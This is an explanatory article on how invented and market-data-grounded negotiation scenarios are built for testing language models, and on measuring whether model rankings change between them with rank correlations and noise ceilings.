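# Synthetic and market-grounded test scenarios for language models, and whether the choice changes model rankings

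## Scenario suites, rankings and what "realistic" can mean

Evaluators usually compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, by giving every model the same test cases and ranking them by average score. Many of the cases are invented, such as a passenger seeking a refund from an airline or a buyer haggling with a seller over a bag of rice. Companies consult these rankings when choosing a model for work with real customers and prices, so it matters whether the invented details affect the rankings.

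A scenario is a test case that specifies a situation, the model's role in it, and a rule for scoring what the model does. A suite is a set of scenarios that come from one procedure and are scored together. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) describes one such procedure. A language model extracted 30 requirements from the policy document for an airline's service agents and wrote three scenarios for each, from routine to awkward, along with eight personas for the simulated customers. The resulting suite had 90 scenarios, each with its own grading rule.

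*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses "scenario" more broadly, for a whole batch of test items. It specifies a run by its scenario, adaptation method (how to prompt the model, for instance with five worked examples) and metric. The narrower sense, a single case, is more convenient for bargaining because every case has its own prices.

A leaderboard is the public list that ranks models by their scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, count it as one of the four components of a benchmark, along with the problem to solve, the data (one part for training, another for evaluation) and the scoring metric. They argue that a score estimates how a model would do on fresh cases from the same source, provided that the test cases are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution and are numerous enough. Applying the result to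 a different set of problems is a further inference, which they call extrapolation, and it needs its own evidence. Anyone who reads a leaderboard of invented scenarios as advice about a real market is extrapolating.

### Haggling over one price

Price bargaining is a convenient test because it can be scored with simple arithmetic. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $90 for a pair of headphones and a buyer will pay no more than $115. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still make a deal. A reservation price often comes from what a party could get elsewhere. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who can get a kilogram of rice on the open market for $2.00 and so has no reason to pay this seller more.

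The prices both sides would accept, in this case anything from $90 to $115, form the bargaining zone (in the literature, the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA). In most tests neither side knows the other's limit, so neither knows how wide the zone is. If the two settle at $100, the buyer has gained $15 out of a possible $25, or 60% of the zone, and the seller has the other 40%. In general, with B for the buyer's limit, S for the seller's and D for the price of the deal:

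buyer's share = (B − D) / (B − S)

seller's share = (D − S) / (B − S)

A share can fall below zero. For example, a buyer model that exceeds its limit and pays $120 for the headphones has captured −20% of the zone.

Surplus efficiency is the average share of the surplus that the tested model captures across all scenarios where a deal is possible, with a failed negotiation counting as zero. It therefore combines two skills, reaching deals and getting a good price. A buyer that captures 60% whenever it reaches a deal, but reaches one only half the time, has a surplus efficiency of 30%. Scenarios where the buyer's limit is below the seller's need a separate score, because the right move is to walk away. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use surplus efficiency as a main measure in the benchmark TERMS-Bench. They ran the same negotiating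 models on it with invented prices and with prices from an Amazon catalogue.

### Why invent anything

The most important reason to invent sellers and prices rather than use real ones is control. Zhang and colleagues put all thirteen models through the same 1,800 negotiations, using fixed seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random draws), so that in each negotiation every model faced the same hidden limits and a counterpart of the same temperament. Luck in the draw of opponents therefore cannot explain why one model did better than another. A real seller could not repeat a negotiation under identical conditions for each model.

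Generating the test data also provides the correct answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) tests how well models find facts in business documents. Its program first fills a database with imaginary landlords, tenants, rents and dates, then writes leases from templates. A database query gives the correct answer to questions such as the total monthly rent from one landlord's leases, so no human annotator has to read them. A new seed produces a new set of leases, so the tester can generate as many sets as the budget allows. This also guards against contamination, where a model has seen a test's facts or answers in training, because a model cannot have memorised leases generated after it was trained.

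Testers sometimes cannot rely on real data, either because company logs hold private emails or travel details or because a product is so new that it has hardly any logs (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026, *SynAE*). Practitioners then generate synthetic records modelled on the real ones but, according to Wang and colleagues, typically don't check them systematically against the originals.

According to Roig, a system that fails to extract known facts from synthetic documents will also fail on real ones, but success on synthetic documents doesn't guarantee anything about real performance. The first claim is a reasonable assumption, but a model could fail on synthetic documents because of a quirk in their templates that no real lease contains.

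### From made-up rice to real ping-pong balls

Between pure fiction and the real world lie several intermediate degrees, and the published tests cover most of them.

The dataset of Miceli-Barone and colleagues is at the fictional end of the range. A language model wrote each product, a short description, personas for the buyer and seller, and a price band. A program then split the band at its midpoint and drew the seller's limit from the lower half and the buyer's from the upper half. For a kilogram of white rice, the band ran from $1.20 to $3.00, so the seller's limit fell between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. The prices are plausible, but they don't come from any shop's records. The method also makes it easy to produce many scenarios, and it yielded 4,561 after duplicates were removed.

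An invented suite can still base its figures on real records. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) has models manage the telephone centres of 14 fictional banks and forecast the effects of changes such as adding evening staff. Siddiqui and Perera estimated how often customers call, how long each call takes and how soon callers hang up from the 1999 records of one anonymous bank. They then varied these figures across the fictional banks, so that calls, for example, take between 1.00 and 1.36 times as long as in the records. In their checks, the simulator reproduced the aggregate outcomes for later months at the anonymous bank and for a second bank.

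The next step is to use real products and price histories, but invent the buyer and seller and guess their price limits. Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, collected 930 popular Amazon products with their price histories. Amazon does not publish what a product costs its seller, so they used the lowest recorded price as the seller's cost and set the buyer's budget at 80% of the highest. For an espresso machine that had sold for between $60 and $120, the seller's limit would be $60 and the buyer's would be $96.

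Tests built from recorded tasks with recorded outcomes involve less guesswork. Besides their fictional banks, Siddiqui and Perera gave the models disguised descriptions of 33 changes that real organisations had made, with only the information available beforehand. They then scored the models' forecasts against what happened. This is a real-outcome test, which needs no simulator or written answer key.

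The last category is live use, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which let Claude models trade on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. But Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and carried out the deals from only one, in which the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented everyone. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 bargained only in versions run for the study, so the comparison between the two models depends on deals that nobody carried out. In that comparison, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller of the same item and paid $2.45 less as a buyer.

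The same mixture appears at almost every step, so "synthetic" and "realistic" work better as labels for the parts of a scenario than for a whole suite. Siddiqui and Perera could take caller patience from 1999 records, but they couldn't use those records to find out how an AI voice agent affects a call centre. They instead assumed that the agent resolves 14% to 36% of calls without staff, a range based on a 2024 customer survey. Xia and colleagues used real products, but the other party was a chatbot. When Zhang and colleagues moved to Amazon prices, they changed the prices and product descriptions but kept the same simulated counterpart. A suite is usually called data-grounded if some of its facts come from real records, whichever facts those are.

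"Realistic" can also mean that a scenario seems plausible to people, whether or not it is based on records. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of how models behave under pressure, 100 people rated test scenarios, some of them machine-written, for plausibility and naturalness. A scenario can score well on such ratings even if every fact in it is false. Raters might well have marked down a real listing as far-fetched, such as the one in Anthropic's market that offered exactly 19 ping-pong balls.

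A higher degree of realism does not necessarily make a suite better. Economists have had the same debate about laboratory and field experiments, and *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) argues against ranking them by realism. Laboratory experiments secure the conditions for telling cause from effect, while field experiments on people who do not know they are being studied measure behaviour in the market as it is. List argues that the two designs estimate different quantities, so a gap between their results need not mean that either went wrong. This is only an analogy for language models, but it suggests that if an invented suite and a data-grounded suite rank the same models differently, both rankings may be correct for the situations they cover.

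### Level, gaps and order

In machine learning, distribution shift usually means that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark for this problem. For rankings, the relevant shift is between two test suites that differ in which situations occur and how often. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested their models on grocery scenarios with limits between $0.60 and $5.00, where a deal is always possible. Xia and colleagues used products priced up to $4,500, and in about one case in twenty the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost. A model could be well suited to one of these bargaining suites and badly suited to the other.

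Such a shift can change the scores in three ways. Take three imaginary models with the following surplus efficiencies on an invented suite, and three results that a data-grounded suite might give:

| Model | Invented suite | Level falls | Gaps widen | Order changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

A buyer who wants the best model would choose differently only in the last column. The other columns matter for other decisions. If A costs twice as much as B, the size of the performance gap determines whether A is worth the extra money. A firm deciding whether to let any model negotiate for it needs to know how well the models perform overall.

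In practice, models' scores can change while their ranking stays almost the same. The best-known example is from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, built by following the original recipe as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new photographs, and the gaps between models widened, but the order of the models hardly changed. In their checks on synthetic data, Wang and colleagues measure the difference in success rates between the real and synthetic tasks separately from the agreement between the two rankings.

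*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls model rankings, rather than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. It cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible. When the main models of the ImageNet era were trained from scratch on ImageNot, they finished in the same order as on ImageNet. The essay limits this claim to older, single-task benchmarks, so the result may not carry over to language models tested on invented scenarios. Language models differ in their training data, and so in how well prepared they are for a given test. Their leaderboards also often combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding weak models can reorder the models at the top.

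A wholesaler that wants a model to negotiate with its suppliers, but has no test of its own, might choose the top model on a leaderboard of made-up negotiations. A suite built on the wholesaler's own products, prices and suppliers might put a different model first. The few direct comparisons give some reason to question whether the order would stay the same. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.67 between rankings from synthetic and real queries about the same kinds of work, where 1 means the identical order.

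## How synthetic scenarios are built and where market data replaces the invention

A program can generate a negotiation scenario by drawing its numbers from formulas, as in Zhang and colleagues' TERMS-Bench, or a language model can write the scenario as a short story with prices, as in the work of Miceli-Barone and colleagues. A catalogue of real products can replace some of the invented content, but more of the scenario remains invented than the label "data-grounded" suggests.

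### Drawing a negotiation from formulas

In TERMS-Bench's invented suite, the product is little more than a placeholder. At each turn the tested model receives its role (buyer or seller), its own limit, the lowest and highest prices it may name (always 100 apart), the number of rounds left, and the recent offers and messages.

To set the two limits, the program draws a midpoint m inside the range and a width z, then moves the same distance up and down:

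buyer's limit = m + z/2

seller's limit = m − z/2

If the range runs from 0 to 100, a midpoint of 50 and a width of 25 put the seller's limit at 37.5 and the buyer's at 62.5. This width is typical, as the median is 24.6. Zhang and colleagues call this regime "overlap". In their "urgency shift" regime, the limits follow the same rule but the counterpart is in more of a hurry. In the "no deal" regime, the program draws a gap and reverses the signs, so with a gap of 25 the buyer would pay at most 37.5 and the seller would want at least 62.5. Small gaps are the hardest to recognise, because a tested model can easily mistake them for a narrow bargaining zone.

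The simulated counterpart has a hidden type, made up of its limit, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Counterparts come in six families, which differ in how strongly they react to the tested model's recent offers and in how much their tone reveals. A "candid" counterpart reacts weakly, and its tone is a fair guide to its stance. A "strategic" one reacts strongly and always sounds neutral. Counterparts in the "adversarial" family are aggressive four times out of five, and they apply pressure in every message.

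Simple rules fix the counterpart's prices. When it is the seller, its first offer is, apart from some random noise:

first offer = limit + h × f × (top of the range − limit)

Here h is a hidden "harshness" between 0.20 and 0.80, and f is an adjustment that falls with urgency and rises with aggression. For a neutral seller of middling urgency, f is 0.85. With a limit of 37.5 and a harshness of 0.5, this seller opens at about 64. Ignoring noise and the seller's reactions to the buyer, each new offer moves roughly 26% of the remaining distance to the limit. The second offer is therefore about 57, which the buyer in the example can already afford.

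Another formula sets the chance that the counterpart accepts what the tested model offers. Without two terms for the tested model's recent concessions, it is:

chance of acceptance = S(6g + u − 2(1 − √(k/K)))

In this formula, g is the counterpart's gain from the offer as a share of the price range, u is the counterpart's urgency, and k is the current round out of K. S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Halfway through the negotiation, the same neutral seller accepts an offer at its limit 48% of the time and an offer 25 points above it 80% of the time. It never accepts an offer below its limit.

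The program settles the price before a language model, GPT-5.2, puts the counterpart's move into words, so the wording cannot change the terms. None of these rules comes from records of real haggling. Zhang and colleagues built the counterpart around features that negotiation researchers study, such as first offers, patterns of concession and deadlines, but they do not claim to have estimated it from human behaviour.

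The suite has 25 negotiations for each combination of three regimes, six families, two roles for the tested model and two choices of who opens, for a total of 1,800. The hidden draws do not depend on the regime, so there are only 600 sets of draws, each used once per regime. The width of the zone and the size of the gap are also linked, so if a negotiation's zone is 40% of the way from the narrowest to the widest allowed, the gap in its no-deal twin is 40% of the way from the smallest to the largest. A model's results in two regimes are therefore directly comparable. The conversations still differ from model to model, since the counterpart responds to the offers it receives.

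### Having a language model write the scenario

The scenarios of Miceli-Barone and colleagues read much more like real sales. They generated scenarios in four price tiers, each covering a different order of magnitude. After removing duplicates, they had 1,516 low-priced, 869 medium, 886 high and 1,290 very high-priced scenarios. The personas address the model directly. In a rice sale, for example, the buyer is a budget-conscious shopper who is stocking up for the week's meals and knows the usual market price, while the seller buys wholesale and hopes for a modest profit.

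This text gives a model material for its arguments but does not determine the limits. The program draws those separately, one from each half of the price band. For rice, where the band is $1.80 wide, the bargaining zone can be anything from almost nothing to $1.80, and averages $0.90, or half the band. The language model presumably based the band on prices it had seen in training, so these figures are closer to a guess at market prices from memory than to pure fiction.

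The tested models can infer that a deal is always possible, since each is told either the other side's exact limit or the interval it was drawn from. For example, a rice buyer that isn't told the seller's exact limit is still told that it lies in the lower half of the band, which is below the buyer's own limit. In TERMS-Bench, the tested model gets no such interval and has to consider that no deal may be possible.

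The published results also cover less variety than a reader might expect from the size of the dataset. The five off-the-shelf models negotiated over ten of the 4,561 scenarios, all low-priced groceries. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 80 negotiations under each of four information conditions, with fresh limits each time, and used the other tiers only to check the behaviour of models they had trained further.

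Those results also can't be used to rank the five models as bargainers. Each model negotiated against itself, and in every deal the buyer's share and the seller's share add up to one. A model's average over both roles is therefore half its deal rate, however well it bargains. All five reached a deal in at least 97% of their negotiations, so they all averaged about 0.5, with differences no larger than about 0.01. The dataset could be used to rank the models only if they negotiated against a common opponent or one another.

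### What the Amazon catalogue supplies

For the data-grounded version of TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule for the limits and the range of allowed prices, and gave the tested model a description of a real product. The products come from AmazonHistoryPrice, a catalogue that Xia and colleagues assembled on 18 November 2023 from the Amazon price tracker camelcamelcamel. They used the site's list of popular products, those that its users were tracking and had recently bought. Some of the price histories go back to 2009.

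The released catalogue has 930 products in 18 categories. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses all 930, with 802 for training and 128 for testing. Zhang and colleagues report 831 products in 14 categories. They required each product's usual price to fall within its category's price bounds, which may explain some of the missing products.

Their generator takes three prices from each product's record: a reference price, such as the historical average, and the lowest and highest prices on record. A quarter of the distance between the lowest and the highest serves as a measure of dispersion, or how much the price moves around. The limits then lie on either side of the reference price:

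seller's limit = reference price − seller's wedge

buyer's limit = reference price + buyer's wedge

Each wedge is a random draw from a bell curve cut off at zero and at the category's price bounds. The seller's curve is centred at a fixed fraction of the distance from the reference price down to the lowest price, and the buyer's at a fixed fraction of the distance up to the highest price. The spread of each curve is a multiple of the dispersion. These fractions and multiples are benchmark settings that Amazon's data does not determine.

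Suppose the headphones from the earlier example have an average price of $100, a low of $80 and a high of $130. The dispersion is then ($130 − $80) / 4 = $12.50. If both fractions and both multiples are set to one half for illustration, the seller's wedge centres on $10 and the buyer's on $15, each with a spread of $6.25. If both draws equal their centres, the seller's limit is $90, the buyer's is $115, and the bargaining zone is $25 wide.

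In absolute terms, this zone is as wide as the typical invented one. The difference is in the range around it. The tested model may name any price within the bounds for the whole category, and if these are $1,000 apart, the zone takes up 2.5% of the range instead of 25%. The real contrast is larger still:

| Median | Invented suite | Amazon suite |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the allowed price range | 100 | $1,694 |
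| Width of the bargaining zone | 24.6 | $28.80 |
| Zone as a share of the range | 24.6% | 1.3% |

The limits also tend to lie near the bottom of the range, at a median of 7% of the way up, because a few expensive products stretch the range for their whole category. In the invented suite, the limits lie near the middle. Patio and garden products, for example, have average prices from $6 to $2,921, and the range must contain them all, so a buyer haggling over the $6 item can offer thousands of dollars for it.

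The prices are real, but Zhang and colleagues chose to use one range for a whole category, so their description of this price geometry as market-realistic is only partly right. If they had used each product's own lowest and highest prices as the bounds, the headphones' range would have been $50, and the zone would have filled half of it. The same Amazon data could have made the zone wider, relative to the price range, than it is in the invented suite.

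### A clue in the reference price

The prompt for the Amazon suite includes the product's name, category, attributes, reference price and historical price range. Whenever a deal is possible, the generator sets the seller's limit below the reference price and the buyer's limit above it, so a model that proposes the reference price is offering a price both sides could accept.

In the no-deal regime, the generator draws a gap in proportion to the dispersion, then sets the buyer's limit half the gap below the same reference price and the seller's limit half the gap above it. With a gap of $12.50, the headphone buyer could pay at most $93.75 and the seller would want at least $106.25.

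A buyer can therefore tell whether a deal is possible by comparing its own limit with the reference price, and a seller can apply the reverse test. The model isn't told this rule but can easily infer it, since a buyer whose limit is below a product's usual price has an obvious reason to doubt that a deal is possible. The invented suite offers no comparable clue because the tested model sees no market price there.

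Real shoppers look up what a product usually costs, so giving the model a reference price makes the scenario more realistic. But in a real market, that price would not reliably lie between the two parties' limits. A shop with old stock might accept much less than the average price, and a customer might be unwilling to pay the average even when the shop would lower its price enough for a deal. The invented limits therefore make the real price more informative than it would be in practice.

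### The same rules on a much longer scale

Amazon's records describe products and their prices, but contain no buyers, sellers' costs or haggling. In the data-grounded suite, the two limits are still invented, as are the counterpart's urgency and stance, its rules for making and accepting offers, and its language.

The counterpart follows the same rules as in the invented suite, but several of those rules set amounts as a share of the allowed price range, so a much wider range changes the dollar amounts. Suppose the category bounds for the headphones are $10 and $1,010. A neutral seller with a limit of $90, a harshness of 0.5 and middling urgency would open at $481 under the formula for first offers. At the usual pace of concession, it would need ten more offers to get below the buyer's limit of $115, while the equivalent seller in the invented suite needed only one more.

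The effect on a simulated buyer is much smaller, because the headphones are near the bottom of the range, leaving the buyer little room to open low. With the same settings and a limit of $115, the buyer would start at about $70, and its third offer would exceed the seller's $90 limit. A tested model therefore faces a far more extreme opening when it plays the buyer than when it plays the seller.

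The acceptance rule changes too. Halfway through a negotiation in the invented suite, raising the buyer's offer from the seller's limit to 25 points above it increased the chance of acceptance from 48% to 80%. For the headphones, raising the offer from $90 to $115 increases the chance from 48% to only 52%, because $25 is such a small part of the $1,000 range. Once an offer is inside the zone, the buyer gains very little by raising it further, so the most profitable approach is to find the seller's limit and stay just above it.

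Two smaller rules have odd consequences. The random noise in the counterpart's offers has a standard deviation of 1% to 8% of the range, depending on the family, or $10 to $80 for the headphones. The program still prevents the counterpart from going beyond its limit or taking back a concession. The counterpart also treats the tested model as rigid if the model's latest concession was less than a tenth of the range. A headphone buyer would have to raise its bid by $100 at once to avoid this, so almost any sensible buyer will count as rigid. This makes conciliatory counterparts more likely to accept the buyer's offers and aggressive ones less likely.

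I calculated these figures by applying the published formulas, with their default settings, to an illustrative product. They suggest that the two suites differ in more than how realistic their prices are. The Amazon suite also tests how well a model copes with a counterpart whose reactions are out of proportion to the product, and this alone could change the model's ranking.

### Different limits from the same price record

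Other benchmarks that use the Amazon catalogue set the buyer's and seller's price limits by different rules. Xia and colleagues use the lowest recorded price as the seller's limit, arguing that Amazon's deepest discount over many years may be close to its cost. They set the buyer's limit at 80% of the highest price to make the task moderately difficult. A lower percentage would have left thin margins and many impossible deals, and a higher one would have made bargaining too easy.

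In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) draw the seller's limit between 60% and 90% of the lowest recorded price. The buyer's limit can range from 40% of the lowest price to slightly above the highest. About 65% of the resulting scenarios allow a deal.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* reproduces the catalogue's record for an artificial Christmas tree, which shows how much these choices matter. The tree's average price was $274.56, its lowest $174.99 and its highest $549.99. The three rules turn this record into the following limits:

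| Rule | Seller's limit | Buyer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | $175 | $440 |
| Zhang and colleagues, with wedges of one half | $225 | $412 |
| Bergemann and colleagues | $105 to $157 | $70 to $587 |

Suppose a buyer settles at $300. For the same product and price history, the buyer captures 53% of the zone under the rule of Xia and colleagues, 60% under that of Zhang and colleagues with the illustrative wedges, and only about 15% under that of Bergemann and colleagues with both limits in the middle of their intervals.

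These limits are also unlikely to resemble real ones. The tree's lowest price dates from January 2017 and its highest from March 2020, so no shopper ever had a choice between them. When Xia and colleagues collected the data, the tree cost $196.64. A buyer who could order it at that price would have had no reason to pay a private seller $225, let alone $412. If a reservation price reflects what a party could get elsewhere, the current price is the best guide in the record to the buyer's limit, but none of the three rules uses it. Xia and colleagues say they avoided it because prices tend to fall the longer a product has been on sale.

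Of the 2,332 listings in Bergemann and colleagues' catalogue, 930 come from Amazon price histories. These are almost certainly the AmazonHistoryPrice data, since that catalogue is the same size. The other 1,402 listings (60%) come from CraigslistBargains, an earlier research dataset based on classified advertisements. Their only real price is the posted one, so Bergemann and colleagues treat it as the highest price and half of it as the lowest. A bicycle advertised at $200 thus gets a "historical" low of $100, a seller's limit between $60 and $90, and a buyer's limit between $40 and $210.

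Their benchmark also replaces the fixed counterpart with language models. Five models negotiate with one another and with themselves over the same 600 listings, 400 of which allow a deal, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. This removes the invented rules for making and accepting offers, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models take part, so the ranking could change with different opponents even if the listings stayed the same.

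The shared source limits how much these benchmarks can confirm one another. All of them use a single day's snapshot of products that were popular on one price-tracking site, with descriptions in English and prices in US dollars. If they ranked the same models in the same order, that would show that the order holds under different rules for limits and opponents. It would be much weaker evidence about other markets, such as wholesale contracts, where a list of popular Amazon products poorly represents what is for sale.

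## Measuring how much of a ranking survives

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two rankings with a rank correlation. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. The two common versions, Spearman's ρ (rho) and Kendall's τ (tau), often give different values for the same two rankings.

### ρ and τ by hand

Suppose five imaginary models have these surplus efficiencies on an invented suite and a data-grounded one:

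| Model | Invented suite | Rank | Data-grounded suite | Rank | Change in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 68% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 66% | 2 | 55% | 3 | 1 |
| C | 60% | 3 | 71% | 1 | 4 |
| D | 52% | 4 | 50% | 4 | 0 |
| E | 40% | 5 | 35% | 5 | 0 |

Model C jumps from third to first and pushes A and B down one place each.

Spearman's ρ depends on how far each model moves. With d for the change in a model's rank and n for the number of models:

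ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared changes add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Kendall's τ depends on pairs of models. Five models form ten pairs, and a pair has swapped if the better model on one suite is the worse one on the other. Here A and C have swapped, and so have B and C:

τ = 1 − 2 × (swapped pairs) / (all pairs) = 1 − 4/10 = 0.60

Both formulas assume that no two models tie. Rearranging the formula for τ gives the share of pairs that swap:

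share of pairs swapped = (1 − τ) / 2

A τ of 0.60 means that 20% of pairs of models swap order, and a τ of 0.90 means that 5% do. At a τ of 0, half the pairs swap, which is the average for a random ordering.

The value of ρ has no equally simple interpretation, because its formula squares the changes in rank, so one long jump lowers it more than several short ones. If A had traded places with B, and D with E, two pairs would again have swapped and τ would still be 0.60, but ρ would be 0.80. In practice ρ is usually higher than τ, so a ρ of 0.8 indicates less agreement than a τ of 0.8.

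### How a high correlation can mislead

Adding very weak models inflates both measures. Suppose the tester adds two poor models, F and G, which finish sixth and seventh on both suites. The original five keep the same order on each suite, but τ rises from 0.60 to 0.81 and ρ from 0.70 to 0.89, because all eleven new pairs agree.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, looked for this effect in a 2024 evaluation of 75 search systems. One ranking used people's judgments of whether the retrieved passages were relevant, and the other used a language model's. An earlier analysis had reported a τ of 0.89 between the two rankings. When Clarke and Dietz dropped the bottom 15 systems, τ fell to 0.84, and the share of swapped pairs rose from about 5.5% to 8%.

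That is a modest change, but among the top 20 systems τ was only 0.51, meaning that the two rankings ordered about a quarter of pairs differently. The system ranked first under automatic judgment came fifth under human judgment. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since people judged only 27 queries and the results have no error bars. Correlations also tend to be lower when the systems compared are close in quality. Even so, 0.51 is the more relevant figure for someone choosing among the leading systems.

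The top model can also change while the correlation across all models stays very high. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied a public leaderboard that ranked 4,576 language models by their average score on six benchmarks. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, whose results almost duplicated those of another benchmark, the new ranking had a τ of 0.946 with the old one. Fewer than 3% of model pairs therefore swapped order, but the leader fell to fourth.

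τ can be high even when the leader falls to fourth, because the 4,576 models form about 10.5 million pairs and only three of those pairs need to swap. The two rankings also share five of their six benchmarks, so a high τ is unsurprising. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, so a buyer content with any of them could ignore the change, unlike a buyer who wanted the single best model. When Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random weightings of the six benchmarks, first place changed in 38% of them.

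The reverse also happens, where the top model stays first but the order below it changes. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four models on finding debris in drone photographs of roads, using 76 real images and 200 generated ones. All four scored lower on the generated images but ranked in the same order. To check whether the larger number of generated images mattered, they drew 10,000 random subsets of 76 generated images. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first in every subset, but the full ranking matched the ranking on real images in only 71% of them.

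This is because Gemini led the second model by 0.22 on the generated images, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the second led the third by only 0.05. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) found a similar pattern among 32 language models of the same size. The gap was large enough for a 25-question test to order the pair reliably in about two-thirds of the top model's comparisons, but in only a third of the comparisons for a model in the middle of the field.

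A correlation over a handful of models is very uncertain. A random shuffle of five models has a τ of at least 0.60 with the original order about 12% of the time. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, measured how well automatic scores for text summaries reproduce human rankings of the programs that wrote them. With 16 programs, the 95% interval for one widely used score ran from a τ of −0.09 to 0.84, so the score might order as few as 8% of pairs wrongly, or more than half.

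A standard approximation gives a rough 95% interval for ρ from the number of models alone:

tanh( arctanh(ρ) ± 1.96 × √(1 + ρ²/2) / √(n − 3) )

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and tanh undoes the stretching, which keeps the interval from going past 1. For the five imaginary models, with a ρ of 0.70, the interval runs from −0.59 to 0.98, which excludes almost nothing. Eleven models are better than five but still few. For the ρ of 0.90 that Zhang and colleagues found with eleven models in TERMS-Bench, the interval is roughly 0.57 to 0.98.

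### The noise ceiling

Two samples from the same suite will often rank the models differently because each contains a limited number of scenarios. The noise ceiling is the rank correlation between two equal-sized samples from one suite. A different suite of the same size can't normally be expected to correlate with the original above this ceiling.

The ceiling depends on the number of scenarios and on how close the models' scores are. Yauney and colleagues checked whether small sets of MMLU-Pro questions ordered pairs of models as the full benchmark did. With ten questions, no selection method correctly ordered models two percentage points apart more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, even random selection ordered them correctly more than 90% of the time.

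Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) used such a ceiling in *BenchBrowser* to separate noise from real disagreement. BenchBrowser is a search tool that takes a description of a use, such as solving puzzles, and retrieves relevant questions from more than 20 benchmarks. Diddee and colleagues tested whether the retrieved questions ranked eight models in the same order as an established benchmark for the same use.

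A ranking based on 30 retrieved questions is much noisier than one based on an established benchmark's 1,000, so comparing the two directly would be unfair. The researchers therefore matched the sample sizes. If the tool retrieved 30 questions, they drew 30 from the benchmark, ranked the models on those, and calculated τ against the ranking from the retrieved questions. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the τ values. For the ceiling, they compared two samples of 30 from the benchmark with each other, again 50 times.

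Diddee and colleagues also compared small samples with the full benchmark. For most uses, the two checks gave similar values, so the benchmark's own ranking was fairly stable even at the smaller size. Its agreement with the ranking from the retrieved questions was often much lower, and sometimes negative. For example, models at the top of a multiple-choice quiz on Hinduism could finish near the bottom on sentence-completion questions about the same religion. Small samples can't explain the gap, because both sets had the same number of questions. Diddee and colleagues attribute it to differences in format and scoring, and to benchmarks that test different skills under one name.

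The same correlation can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the ceiling. If an invented and a data-grounded suite have a τ of 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.72, there is hardly any evidence that changing suites affected the order. If the ceiling is 0.95, the change almost certainly did affect it. A tester should measure the ceiling in both suites, because the noisier one limits how well they can agree. If a suite is large enough, the two samples used to measure its ceiling should share no scenarios, because shared scenarios make the ceiling look higher than it is.

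### Giving every model the same scenarios

Part of the noise comes from luck in the draw of scenarios, and a tester can remove much of it by giving every model the same ones, as Zhang and colleagues did with their fixed seeds. The saving follows from the formula for the variance of a difference:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If some scenarios are easier for both models, their results have positive covariance, which makes the difference between the results less noisy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction in noise "free" because it needs no extra test cases.

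Suppose model A leads model B by 3 percentage points over 400 scenarios, and each model's results have a standard deviation of 30 points. If the models were tested on separate sets of scenarios, the standard error of the difference would be √((900 + 900)/400), or 2.1 points. The lead would be only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck. If they were tested on the same scenarios and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points. The lead would then be 2.0 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96.

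The saving depends entirely on that correlation, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves for simulated economies. The saving can be small. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how much image models' accuracy changes when pictures are altered. Matching each picture with its altered version cut the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for the most extreme alterations. In a negotiation, two models start from the same position, but their conversations diverge after the first offers, which probably weakens the correlation.

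The ceilings in BenchBrowser may be lower than they would be if every model answered the same questions. Diddee and colleagues describe drawing a subsample for each model, and these subsamples may contain different questions. Zhi and colleagues, by contrast, used the same subset of drone images for all four models.

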